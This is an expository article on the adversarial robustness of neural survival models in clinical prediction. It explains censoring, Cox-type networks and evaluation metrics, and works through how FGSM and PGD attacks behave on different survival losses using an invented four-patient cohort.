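# Adversarial robustness of neural survival models in clinical prediction: FGSM and PGD attacks

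## What does a survival model predict, and what is an attack on one?

A survival model estimates how long a patient has until an event such as death, relapse or kidney failure. Medical researchers use these models to find out which traits matter for an outcome and to advise patients on treatment. For decades the standard tool was a statistical model built on a weighted sum. More recently, researchers have replaced the sum with neural networks. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) points to an incomplete online catalogue of more than 60 such designs.

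A small change in a neural network's input can greatly change its output. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's predictions hold up under the most damaging input changes within some limit. The two usual ways of searching for such changes, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), both use the model's own gradients. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which choose between labels. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (Potter, Maxenti and Everett, 2023) describes methods for making survival models robust to altered inputs as underexplored. A survival model has no label to flip, so defining an attack on one starts with what it predicts and how researchers score those predictions.

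### Event times and censoring

Take four invented patients who have all had an operation for cancer. The clock starts on the day of the operation. (Chen stresses that time zero has to mean the same thing for everyone in the data.)

| Patient | Months observed | What happened then | Relative hazard from an imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | died | 4 |
| B | 7 | moved away, alive | 2 |
| C | 10 | died | 1 |
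| D | 16 | died | 3 |

The event time is the time from the operation to death. The table gives it exactly for A, C and D, but for B we know only that it is longer than 7 months. Statisticians call this partial knowledge censoring (strictly, right-censoring, because the missing event lies to the right on the time axis).

A censoring rate of one in four is low by clinical standards. *DeepHit* (Lee, Zame and colleagues, 2018) used records of 60,400 heart transplant recipients, 51% of them censored, and a set of cancer registry data in which 83% were censored. Dropping these patients would bias the model, since people who have not yet had the event may well have traits that protect them from it. Treating month 7 as the month of B's death would be worse. Survival models therefore use the fact that B was alive at 7 months, without assigning a time of death. The usual assumption is that, among patients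 with the same data, the time of leaving the study is unrelated to the time of the event. That assumption would be doubtful if B had left to enter a hospice.

### Survival function, hazard and cumulative hazard

The survival function S(t|x) is the probability that a patient with data x, such as age, blood values and tumour stage, is still event-free at time t. It starts at 1 and falls over time. It crosses one half at the median survival time, which is often the single number a doctor quotes.

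The hazard h(t|x) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. It is a rate per unit of time, so unlike a probability it can be larger than 1. Adding it up from the start until t, or integrating it, gives the cumulative hazard H(t|x), and the survival function follows from that:

S(t|x) = exp(−H(t|x))

Each of these three functions determines the other two. If patient A has a constant hazard of 0.08 per month, the cumulative hazard after 10 months is 0.8, and the chance of being alive then is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. The median survival time is 8.7 months.

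### The Cox model and its neural version

The model that David Cox published in 1972 splits the hazard into a part that depends only on time and a part that depends only on the patient:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(G(x))

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which all patients share, and G(x) is the log-risk score, a single number for each patient. In Cox's original version, G(x) is a weighted sum of the patient's variables. The relative hazard in the table above is exp(G(x)), so in the imaginary model A has four times the hazard of C at every moment. The proportional hazards assumption is that this ratio stays fixed over time. Chen shows that, as a result, two patients' survival curves can never cross. The patient with the higher score has the worse outlook at every time point.

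Cox's other idea was a way to fit G without knowing h₀. At the moment of each observed death, take everyone who was still under observation and alive just before it. This group is the risk set. Given that one person in the group died at that moment, the model implies a probability that it was the person who in fact died. The partial likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all observed deaths:

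L = ∏ exp(G(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(G(xⱼ))

The product is over the patients i who died, and the sum is over the patients j in the risk set when i died. The baseline hazard appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

In the invented cohort, all four patients are at risk when A dies, and their relative hazards add up to 10, so A's term is 4/10. Only C and D are still at risk when C dies, so C's term is 1/4. Only D is left at the last death, so D's term is 1. The partial likelihood is 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.10. Patient B is censored and has no term, but still affects the fit because B's relative hazard is in the first denominator. The model rates D as riskier than C, although C died first, and this lowers the partial likelihood. Swapping their two relative hazards raises it to 0.30.

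DeepSurv, by Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2016), keeps all of this and changes only G. It replaces the weighted sum with an ordinary feed-forward network with one output node, trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the partial likelihood. David Faraggi and Richard Simon had tried this in 1995 with a very small network, but later studies could not show that it beat the linear model. Such a network, here called a Cox-type network, can represent interactions that nobody specified in advance, such as a drug that helps only older patients. Katzman and colleagues proposed using this ability to recommend treatments. They run the same patient through the network once for each treatment, subtract one score from the other, and recommend the treatment with the lower risk. An altered input that changes the sign of the difference would reverse the recommendation.

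A Cox-type network learns only relative risks. El-Badisy (2026) points out in *SurvDNN* that the network's raw scores are not calibrated survival probabilities, and that Breslow estimation has to supply the baseline cumulative hazard. At each time of death, it adds the number of deaths divided by the sum of the relative hazards in the risk set. In the cohort, the baseline cumulative hazard is 1/10 after A's death and 1/10 + 1/4 = 0.35 after C's. The predicted chance of surviving 10 months is then exp(−4 × 0.35), or 25%, for A and 70% for C. Any error in G(x) passes through two exponentials before it reaches the survival probability.

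### The exponential version, DeepHit and neural MTLR

A simpler way to get full survival curves is to assume that the baseline hazard is constant over time, as Potter and colleagues do in SAWAR, their method for training robust survival networks. The baseline is then a single number that the network can absorb into its last layer, and the model becomes h(t|x) = exp(G(x)), with S(t|x) = exp(−exp(G(x)) · t). This gives a complete formula for every patient's survival curve, but the assumption is strong. After an operation, for example, the risk of death is rarely the same in the first week as in the second year.

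DeepHit does not assume proportional hazards. Lee and colleagues divide time into steps, one month long in their experiments, and the network predicts the probability that the patient dies in each step. A softmax layer turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. The survival function at month 10 is the sum of the probabilities for all later months. In training, a patient who died contributes the predicted probability for the month of death, and a censored patient such as B contributes the total probability for all months after month 7. The loss also has a ranking term, which favors predictions in which A, at the time of A's death, has a higher probability of having died than anyone who lived longer. DeepHit can also handle competing risks, such as death from cancer and death from heart disease, with a separate branch of the network for each.

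Multi-task logistic regression (MTLR) also divides time into intervals but computes the probabilities differently. It represents each patient's outcome as a sequence with one entry per boundary between intervals, 1 if the patient has died by then and 0 if not. With boundaries at 6 and 12 months, patient A gets (1, 1), C gets (0, 1) and D gets (0, 0). The sequence (1, 0) is impossible because it would mean that a patient "comes back to life" (*Deep-CR MTLR*, 2020). The model computes one number per boundary, adds up the numbers wherever a sequence has a 1, and converts the totals into probabilities over the possible sequences. B was alive at 7 months, so both (0, 1) and (0, 0) are possible, and the likelihood adds their probabilities. The original version computes the numbers as weighted sums. Fotso (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Survival Analysis Based on a Multi-Task Framework*, replaced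 these with a neural network to create neural MTLR. Chen treats MTLR as a special case of DeepHit with a particular choice of network. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) mentions work from the same year that fits MTLR on top of a large network pretrained on tables.

DeepSurv and the exponential version reduce the patient's record to a single number, G(x), so an altered record can only raise or lower the whole survival curve. With DeepHit or neural MTLR, an altered record can also change the curve's shape, for instance by moving predicted deaths from the first year to the third.

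### Three ways to score the predictions

The **concordance index (C-index)** is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. A pair is comparable if the patient with the shorter observed time had the event. In the cohort, A can be compared with B, C and D, since A died before any of them left observation, and C can be compared with D. B can't be compared with C or D, because nobody knows whether B outlived them. That leaves four pairs. The model correctly gives A a higher risk than B, C and D, but wrongly gives D a higher risk than C, so the C-index is 3/4, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Models without a single risk score need a variant that compares the two patients' predicted survival at the time of the earlier death. For proportional hazards models, this variant equals the ordinary C-index.

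Published C-indices for neural and linear survival models often differ only slightly. On SUPPORT, a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, Katzman and colleagues reported 0.618 for DeepSurv and 0.583 for the linear Cox model. The gap was much wider on simulated data with a strongly curved risk function (0.649 against 0.507). Fotso found the same pattern with neural MTLR, which scored far higher than Cox on one simulated dataset (0.70 against 0.53) but was nearly level with it on records of heart attack patients (0.80 against 0.79). An attack that lowered DeepSurv's C-index on SUPPORT by 0.04 would therefore leave it below the linear model's score on unaltered records.

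**Integrated Brier score (IBS).** Adding the same positive amount to every patient's G(x) lowers every predicted survival probability but leaves the C-index unchanged, because the C-index depends only on order. The Brier score detects this shift. At a given time, it takes each patient's predicted survival probability, subtracts 1 if the patient is alive and 0 if dead, and averages the squares. If the cohort has a constant baseline hazard of 0.02 per month, so that A's hazard is 0.08 as in the earlier example, the Brier score at 6 months is 0.13, which is better than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone.

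By 12 months B has left, and nobody knows whether B is alive. The standard correction gives more weight to patients who stayed after others had left, so C and D each count one and a half times to make up for B's absence. The score is now 0.37, mostly because the model gave C a 79% chance of surviving the year and C died in month 10. The IBS is the average of the Brier score over a chosen period, and lower is better. Its correction for censoring relies on a good estimate of how censoring works. In El-Badisy's simulations with Cox-type networks, which involved no attack, the IBS stayed low until about 70% of patients were censored and then rose sharply at 90%.

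The **negative log-likelihood** measures how improbable the data are under the model, and again lower is better. A patient who died contributes the predicted probability density at the time of death to the likelihood, and a censored patient contributes the predicted probability of surviving past the last contact. In terms of the hazard, each patient adds H(t|x) to the negative log-likelihood, and those who died also add −log h(t|x). With the same constant baseline, the cohort's average is 2.75, and C alone accounts for more than a third of the total. Unlike the partial likelihood, the negative log-likelihood requires a full model of the hazard, including the baseline, which is one reason the exponential version is convenient.

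Chen warns that many of the common measures can score a wrong model above the true one, and advises using several together.

### Evasion attacks, budgets and access

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model without changing its parameters or the patients themselves. Suppose somebody alters the record of A, who dies in month 4, so that the relative hazard falls from 4 to 1.5. This takes a drop of about 1 in G(x). With the constant baseline, A's predicted chance of surviving 10 months rises from 45% to 74%. A now ranks below B and D in predicted risk, and the cohort's C-index falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

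The attack budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to each input variable. Without such a limit, anyone could change a prediction by entering a different patient's data. Survival networks usually take standardised inputs, so ε is naturally measured in standard deviations. If systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to 2 mmHg in either direction. An attacker may change every variable by the full amount at once, so a record with 30 variables can contain 30 small changes that all push the prediction the same way. The allowed records form an ℓ∞ ball around the original. Potter and colleagues use this ball in their experiments and change only the patient's data, not the recorded time or event.

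An attack on a survival model also needs a stated goal. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but success against a survival model could mean a predicted risk that is too high, one that is too low, or a scrambled ranking of patients. *SurvAttack* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to censoring, because a survival model has to predict times for patients whose events were observed and also rank all patients, including censored ones.

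Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. With white-box access they have its parameters and can compute its gradients, which FGSM and PGD require. With black-box access they see only the outputs and have to work by trial and error. *SurvAttack* describes a black-box attack that edits patients' electronic health records.

### Tampering and stress tests

There are two reasons to run such attacks. One is to study tampering, in which a person with something to gain changes a record so that the model's estimate comes out too high or too low. Whether this is a realistic worry depends on who could reach the record and what they could change without being caught. For this purpose, it makes sense to require that the altered record still look plausible.

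The other is a stress test for ordinary error, which requires no attacker. Clinical data contain many small mistakes. Potter and colleagues list illegible handwriting, poor record-keeping and noise from medical equipment, and add that hospitals may deliberately blur data to protect patients' privacy. FGSM and PGD then search for the combination of errors, each no larger than ε, that would harm the prediction most.

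A gradient attack shows how much damage an input error of a given size could do, but it reveals little about how often errors would do that much. Real measurement errors are not chosen to mislead the model, so in a record with 30 variables most of their effects will partly cancel, and the typical damage will be well below what the attack finds. The result is also informative only if the error budget ε is realistic for each variable. An ε of 0.1 may be too large for a patient's age, which hospitals usually know exactly, and far too small for a blood pressure taken once in a busy clinic.

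## How do FGSM and PGD work on a survival model?

FGSM and PGD search the allowed records around a patient's real one using the gradient of an attack loss J(x), which rises as the prediction gets worse. The gradient is taken with respect to the patient's data. Backpropagation computes it, just as it computes gradients with respect to the model's parameters during training. The attack then changes the data while keeping the parameters fixed.

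### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image classifiers. They treated the loss as a straight-line function of the input near the original record x. If each variable may change by at most ε, a straight-line loss rises most when every variable moves by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

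x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

Suppose a model uses three standardised variables, and the gradient of the loss is 0.5 for age, −0.3 for albumin and 0.02 for blood pressure. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises age and blood pressure by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers albumin by the same amount. The loss rises by about 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.02) = 0.082. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attack methods, describes a variant that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. If we scale that step so that no variable changes by more than 0.1, blood pressure barely changes and the loss rises by only 0.068.

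Although FGSM needs only one gradient per record, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to give a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. But its step is the best one only for a straight-line approximation of the loss, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was meant to be fast, not optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it is exact for logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss for a given label moves in only one direction as the score rises. A neural survival model may meet neither condition, because its score is not a weighted sum and the loss for a patient who died can fall and then rise again as the score goes up.

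### PGD: many small steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard stronger attack. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random record within the attack budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current record.
3. Move every variable by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a variable is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
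5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from another random record, as often as time allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 in one formula are

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

where Π is the projection in step 4. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a variable that moves up three times would end 0.12 above its original value, and the projection brings it back to 0.10. FGSM is the special case of one step of size ε from the unaltered record. (Potter and colleagues print a version for survival models that starts from the unaltered record and uses the raw gradient.)

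Together, the steps have to be large enough to reach the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits, and 7 steps of 2 for a budget of 8 on small colour photographs, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. On the photographs, an ordinarily trained network classified 92.7% of the originals correctly, but only 27.5% after FGSM and 1.2% after seven steps of PGD.

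Restarts mattered less. On a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, which the researchers took as evidence that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from image classifiers and their usual loss, and the survival losses below have a different shape.

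### The full likelihood

An attack on a classifier usually raises the loss it was trained to lower. For a survival model, the attacker could raise the full negative log-likelihood, the negative log partial likelihood or a smooth measure of ranking errors. The attacker could also push the predicted risk up or down, regardless of error. These choices can move the same patient's record in opposite directions.

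The full likelihood is easiest to follow in the exponential model, where the hazard is exp(G(x)). Let t be the patient's recorded time, let d be 1 if the event happened and 0 if the patient was censored, and let Λ be the predicted cumulative hazard at time t, which is t · exp(G). From the formulas that Chen gives, one patient's contribution to the negative log-likelihood is

J = t · exp(G) − d · G

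and its derivative with respect to the log-risk score is

dJ/dG = t · exp(G) − d = Λ − d

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the patient's data is (Λ − d) · ∇ₓG. The outcome affects only the factor (Λ − d), so FGSM can produce only two altered records for each patient. In one, every variable moves in the direction that raises G, and in the other, every variable moves the opposite way.

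For a censored patient, d is 0 and Λ is positive, so the attack always pushes the predicted risk up. This is true for any survival likelihood, including those used by DeepHit and neural MTLR, not just the exponential model. A censored patient adds −log S(t|x) to the negative log-likelihood, and that term rises only if the predicted chance of surviving past the last contact falls.

For a patient who had the event, the direction of the attack depends on whether Λ is above or below 1. In the exponential model, the mean predicted survival time is 1/exp(G), so Λ is below 1 if the patient died earlier than this mean. In that case the model overestimated survival time, and the attack increases the error by lowering the predicted risk. If the patient died later than the mean, the attack raises the predicted risk.

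If the model is exactly right and no patient is censored, the values of Λ at death follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. About 63% of them are below 1, so the attack lowers the predicted risk of most patients. For censored patients, the attack raises the predicted risk instead. In DeepHit's cancer registry data, 83% of patients were censored, so an attack on the full likelihood would raise the predicted risk of at least that share.

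For censored patients, a higher loss does not always mean a worse prediction. Patient B in the invented cohort moved away in month 7. If B died in month 8, a higher predicted risk would have been more accurate, but it would still increase the loss.

### The partial likelihood

DeepSurv trains on the partial likelihood instead. A patient's score G appears in the patient's own term, if the patient died, and in the denominator for every death that happened while the patient was still under observation. Differentiating the negative log partial likelihood gives

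(sum of the patient's shares) − d

where the patient's share at each death is exp(G) divided by the sum of exp(G) over everyone then at risk. Adding up the shares gives exp(G) times the Breslow estimate of the baseline cumulative hazard, which is the model's predicted cumulative hazard for that patient. The gradient is therefore again Λ − d, but with Λ estimated from the group. Statisticians call d − Λ the martingale residual, so the gradient is minus the martingale residual.

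Here are both gradients for the invented cohort. The full likelihood uses the constant baseline hazard of 0.02 per month from the earlier examples.

| Patient | Outcome | Full likelihood, Λ − d | Partial likelihood, Λ − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | died, month 4 | 0.32 − 1 = −0.68 | 0.40 − 1 = −0.60 |
| B | censored, month 7 | 0.28 − 0 = +0.28 | 0.20 − 0 = +0.20 |
| C | died, month 10 | 0.20 − 1 = −0.80 | 0.35 − 1 = −0.65 |
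| D | died, month 16 | 0.96 − 1 = −0.04 | 2.05 − 1 = +1.05 |

The two losses agree on A, B and C but not on D. With the constant baseline, the predicted number of deaths in the cohort is 1.76, but three patients died. The Breslow baseline is fitted to these four patients, so their predicted cumulative hazards add up to exactly three, and D's is much higher than with the constant baseline.

The gradients in the last column add up to zero, as they always do with this loss, because adding the same amount to every patient's score leaves the partial likelihood unchanged. An attacker can therefore increase the loss only by changing patients' predicted risks relative to one another.

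A patient's gradient also depends on who else is in the batch, the group on which the attacker computes the loss. In the full cohort, C's gradient is −0.65. In a batch of only A and C, C's shares are 1/5 at A's death and 1 at C's own, so the gradient is 1.2 − 1 = +0.20 and the attack on C reverses. In any batch without tied times, the attack lowers the risk of a patient who dies first and raises the risk of one who dies last with nobody else left at risk. Researchers reporting an attack on the partial likelihood should therefore state the batch size and whether the attack altered all records at once or one at a time.

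### A smooth ranking loss

The C-index stays the same until two patients swap places and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and is no use to FGSM or PGD. Potter and colleagues use a smooth substitute. For each comparable pair in which patient i died before patient j's recorded time tⱼ, their ranking loss adds

exp( F(tᵢ|xⱼ) − F(tᵢ|xᵢ) )

where F = 1 − S is the predicted probability of having died by then. Raising this loss means lowering the risk of the patient who died first and raising the risk of the one who lived longer. A censored patient can only be the longer-lived member of a comparable pair, so here too the attack pushes censored patients towards higher risk.

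C is in two pairs, one with A, whom C outlived, and one with D, who outlived C. With the constant baseline, the pair with A contributes +0.06 to the gradient of C's score and the pair with D contributes −0.21, so the attack lowers C's predicted risk. The attack raises D's predicted risk because D is the longer-lived patient in both of D's pairs.

Potter and colleagues add the ranking loss, weighted by one over the batch size, to the full negative log-likelihood. For D in a batch of four, this changes the gradient from −0.04 to +0.11. A small ranking term is enough to reverse the attack on a patient whose Λ is close to 1.

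Now suppose the budget allows each patient's G to move by 1 in either direction. If every patient moves in the direction that FGSM picks for the full likelihood, the cohort's C-index falls from 0.75 to 0.50. With the directions for the partial likelihood or the ranking loss, it falls to 0.25, which is unsurprising because both of those losses are about order. But those directions also raise the average negative log-likelihood under the full likelihood from 2.75 to 3.45, while the directions picked for the full likelihood itself raise it to only 3.39. The whole difference comes from D, whose G moves in the wrong direction when FGSM attacks the full likelihood.

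### When FGSM goes the wrong way

For a patient who had the event, the exponential model's loss can be written as

J = Λ − ln Λ + constant

This loss is lowest at Λ = 1 and rises at different rates on either side. Λ grows exponentially as G increases, but −ln Λ grows only linearly as G decreases. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it can't take into account how the loss behaves on the other side of the minimum.

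For a patient with Λ = 0.9, the derivative is −0.1, so FGSM lowers the risk. If G can move by 1 either way, Λ ends at 0.33 and the loss, leaving out the constant, rises from 1.01 to 1.44. Raising the risk instead would have taken Λ to 2.45 and the loss to 1.55. FGSM misses this higher loss because the loss falls slightly before it rises in that direction, so the gradient points the other way.

More generally, if G can move by r in either direction, raising it does more damage than lowering it whenever Λ is greater than 2r / (eʳ − e⁻ʳ). This threshold is 0.85 for r = 1 and 0.55 for r = 2. FGSM picks the wrong direction for every patient who died with a Λ between the threshold and 1. If the model is exactly right and no patient is censored, that is about 6% of patients for r = 1 and 21% for r = 2. In each case, FGSM lowers a risk that it should have raised, so it understates how much damage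 the budget allows. At Λ = 1, the gradient is zero, so FGSM does not change the record, although any change in G would raise the loss.

PGD fails in the same way if it starts from the unaltered record. The first small step lowers Λ from 0.9, the gradient still points toward lower Λ, and every later step lowers it further. Recomputing the gradient helps when the network's score is curved, but it doesn't help here because the search is on the wrong side of the low point.

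A random start can put it on the right side. For the patient with Λ = 0.9, the random change has to raise G by at least 0.11. This becomes less likely as the number of variables grows, because their random changes mostly cancel. If G is a sum of 30 equally important variables and can move by 1 in total, about one random start in six raises G enough, and 20 starts have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. But with Λ = 0.6 and a G that can move by 2, fewer than one start in a hundred raises G enough, and 20 starts will usually all fail. The survey of attack methods mentions RAND-FGSM, which adds a random change to the single-step attack and has the same weakness here.

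It is safer to run PGD twice, once to maximize G and once to minimize it, and keep the record with the higher loss. As a function of G, the loss has a single low point and no peaks, so its highest value within the budget is always at one end of G's range. Two runs are therefore enough for one patient if PGD finds both ends. The same applies to an attack on one patient through the partial likelihood, with everyone else's data fixed. If the attacker alters a whole batch at once, the best choice for one patient depends on the choices for the others, and 30 patients allow about a billion combinations of raising and lowering G.

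This also limits which findings from the work on images apply here. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from almost any starting point, but for the patient with Λ = 0.9 the two ends of the range have different losses, and which end PGD reaches depends on where it starts. They did see something related, in that some of the damaging changes pointed against the gradient at the original image.

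DeepHit and neural MTLR have no single score for an attack to raise or lower. If a patient died in month 10, an attack on DeepHit's likelihood moves predicted probability from month 10 to earlier months, later months or both. Random restarts are still useful, but "higher risk" and "lower risk" have a clear meaning only after the attacker chooses a more specific target, such as the predicted chance of surviving one year.

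### What the attacker has to know

An attack on any of the losses above requires white-box access and the patient's outcome, meaning the recorded time and whether the event happened. The partial likelihood and the ranking loss also require the outcomes and data of the other patients in the batch.

These losses depend on the patient's outcome, which has not happened yet when a doctor uses the model on a new patient. Someone who tampers with that patient's record therefore cannot compute attacks on these losses. Researchers run them on old records as stress tests.

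For a Cox-type network this is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because the outcome only decides whether to push G up or down. A person who wants a patient to look sicker, perhaps to move the patient up a waiting list, already knows the direction and can use G itself as the attack loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓG(x))

Replacing the plus sign with a minus makes the patient look healthier. If G is a weighted sum, this step is exact because G has no minimum to overshoot. Potter and colleagues include a test of this kind, which does not use the outcome and bounds the highest hazard that any record within the budget could produce.

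Raising everyone's risk score G by the same amount leaves the C-index unchanged and may barely change the negative log-likelihood. If every G in the invented cohort rises by 1, the average negative log-likelihood only goes from 2.75 to 2.76, but patient C's predicted chance of surviving 10 months drops from 82% to 58%.

An attacker can also aim for a particular prediction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted form of FGSM, in which the attacker picks a false label and lowers its loss. With a survival model, the attacker can invent an outcome, such as death in month 2, and lower the loss for that outcome. In the exponential model, this moves the mean predicted survival time towards two months. FGSM may overshoot the target because it always uses the whole perturbation budget, whereas PGD with small steps can stop close to it.

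Replacing the missing outcome with the model's own prediction works badly. If the attacker uses the predicted median survival time as the time of death, Λ is ln 2 (about 0.69) for every patient, so the attack always lowers the risk. If the attacker uses the mean survival time of the exponential model, Λ is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero.

An attacker may know the patients' outcomes but not the model. *SurvAttack* presents a black-box attack for this case, in which a change to the input succeeds if it reverses a correctly ranked pair of patients and moves the predicted survival time further from the true one. For each patient, the attack raises or lowers the predicted survival time, whichever harms the ranking more.

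An attacker without access to the model can still use gradients through a transfer attack. They train a substitute network on similar data, run PGD on it, and give the altered records to the real model. Mądry and colleagues tested this with two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Images altered by running PGD on one copy cut the other's accuracy to 6.6%. Direct attacks cut it to 1.2% with PGD and 27.5% with FGSM, so PGD on a substitute did more damage than FGSM on the model itself. Keeping a survival model's parameters secret may therefore give a hospital little protection against an attacker with similar patient records, although networks trained on different hospitals' data would resemble each other less than those two copies did.

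## Why can a small change in the input move a Cox-type network so far?

In the linear Cox model with coefficients β₁ to β_d, an attacker raises the log-risk score most by moving every standardised variable by the full budget ε in the direction of its coefficient's sign. The score then rises by

ΔG = ε · (|β₁| + … + |β_d|)

This multiplies the hazard by exp(ΔG) and turns a survival probability S into

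S′ = S^exp(ΔG)

If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the hazard rises by a factor of 1.105. A survival probability of 0.80 then falls to 0.78, and few doctors would change a patient's treatment because of that difference.

A network has no fixed coefficient for each variable, so the gradient takes the place of the coefficients. Each partial derivative of G gives the rate at which the score rises with one variable near this patient's record. The sum of their absolute values, here called the gradient sum, varies from patient to patient. Multiplying it by ε gives a first-order estimate of how far the worst small change can move G. With a gradient sum of 10, the same ε multiplies the hazard by 2.72, and a predicted survival probability of 0.80 falls to about 0.55.

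| Gradient sum | Change in G at ε = 0.1 | Hazard multiplied or divided by | 0.80 falls to | 0.80 rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.19 | 0.97 |

The same arithmetic holds for every proportional hazards model. Chen includes the exponential, Weibull and classical Cox models and DeepSurv in this family.

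### When the first-order estimate fails

The gradient gives the network's slope only at the patient's own record. Potter and colleagues use networks with leaky ReLU units, whose response is a straight line with one kink, so the network's score is made up of many linear pieces. The gradient's estimate of the change in score is exact until the altered record crosses into another piece. Suppose G depends on one variable, with a slope of 1 for the first 0.05 standard deviations and 20 after that. At ε = 0.1 the estimate is 0.1, but the true change is 1.05. If the steep piece comes first, the estimate is 2 and the true change is still 1.05.

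A guaranteed limit requires the largest gradient sum anywhere within the budget, called a local Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute exactly for a network. A crude substitute takes the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit in each layer and multiplies these sums across the layers. The resulting limit is usually far too high because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. Certified bounds are tighter because they follow the allowed range of inputs through the network layer by layer.

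### An indirect measurement on ten datasets

Potter and colleagues computed a certified upper bound of this kind on the hazard of every test patient, then used these bounds to calculate the negative log-likelihood. At large budgets, nearly all of that loss comes from the hazards, so its logarithm rises about as fast as the bound on G for the most exposed patients. On the Framingham heart disease data, the loss rose from 4.6 million at ε = 0.9 to 22.4 million at ε = 1. This is a factor of 4.9, which corresponds to a rise of about 16 in the bound on G per unit of ε. The table gives the same calculation for all ten datasets, using DRAFT, a baseline survival network trained without adversarial training.

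| Dataset | Patients | Input columns | Rise in the bound on G per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| stagec (prostate cancer) | 146 | 18 | 8 |
| retinopathy (diabetic eye disease) | 394 | 11 | 7 |
| zinc (oesophageal cancer) | 431 | 20 | 14 |
| prostate (prostate cancer) | 502 | 25 | 10 |
| LeukSurv (leukaemia) | 1,043 | 29 | 17 |
| TRACE (heart attack) | 1,878 | 6 | 11 |
| Aids2 (AIDS) | 2,839 | 12 | 11 |
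| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,699 | 17 | 16 |
| dataDIVAT1 (kidney transplant) | 5,943 | 16 | 6 |
| flchain (blood proteins and mortality) | 7,874 | 32 | 56 |

These figures are bounds, not changes that an attack achieved. Such bounds usually loosen as the budget grows, so the networks' actual gradient sums are probably lower. Still, a gradient sum of around 10 seems plausible for a survival network with ordinary training.

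### The exponential link

The survival probability depends on G through two exponentials, and the second dampens the first. If Λ is the predicted cumulative hazard at some time, the derivative of the survival probability with respect to G is −Λ · exp(−Λ), whose size never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. Raising G by 1 can lower a survival probability by at most 35 percentage points, from 56% to 21%. A predicted survival of 99% drops only to 97%.

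The hazard has no such ceiling, and neither does the full negative log-likelihood. A censored patient whose predicted chance of surviving past the last contact is 0.80 adds 0.22 to the loss, but about 4,900 if G rises by 10. On flchain, the loss that Potter and colleagues computed from certified bounds rose from 1,100 with no perturbation to 1.6 × 10²² at ε = 1. Much of that increase comes from the exponential link, since the predicted survival probabilities would have been close to zero long before the loss grew that large.

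DeepSurv's partial likelihood is less sensitive than a full likelihood to changes in the scores. Each death contributes the logarithm of a sum of exponentiated scores, minus the score of the patient who died, so if every score moves by at most r, the contribution changes by at most 2r. The exponential link is thus a proven cause of exploding hazards and full likelihoods, but it explains much less of the change in survival probabilities, which depends mainly on how far G moves.

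### The unbounded score

DeepSurv and the networks of Potter and colleagues end in a plain output node that doesn't limit G. A designer could restrict G to a range such as −3 to 3. No patient's hazard could then be more than about 400 times another's, and losses like the one on flchain would be impossible.

But the algebra implies that the missing ceiling matters only for large attack budgets. With a gradient sum of 10 and ε = 0.1, G moves by 1. A score capped at −3 and 3 has room for that change and can be arbitrarily steep between those limits. The linear Cox model's score is also unbounded, yet it barely moved in the first example.

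### Many input variables

Each additional variable gives the attacker another input to change. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear model with d independent, equally important variables. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 1, each coefficient must have an absolute value of 1/√d, so the absolute coefficients add up to √d, which is 5.5 for 30 variables and 10 for 100. Even a linear Cox model with 100 variables can therefore reach the 2.72-fold hazard of the earlier example.

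Random errors do not add up in this way. If every variable has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in G also has a standard deviation of 0.1, whether the model has 3 variables or 300. The worst case is a model in which all variables are equally important, and the sum is smaller if the model relies on only a few of them.

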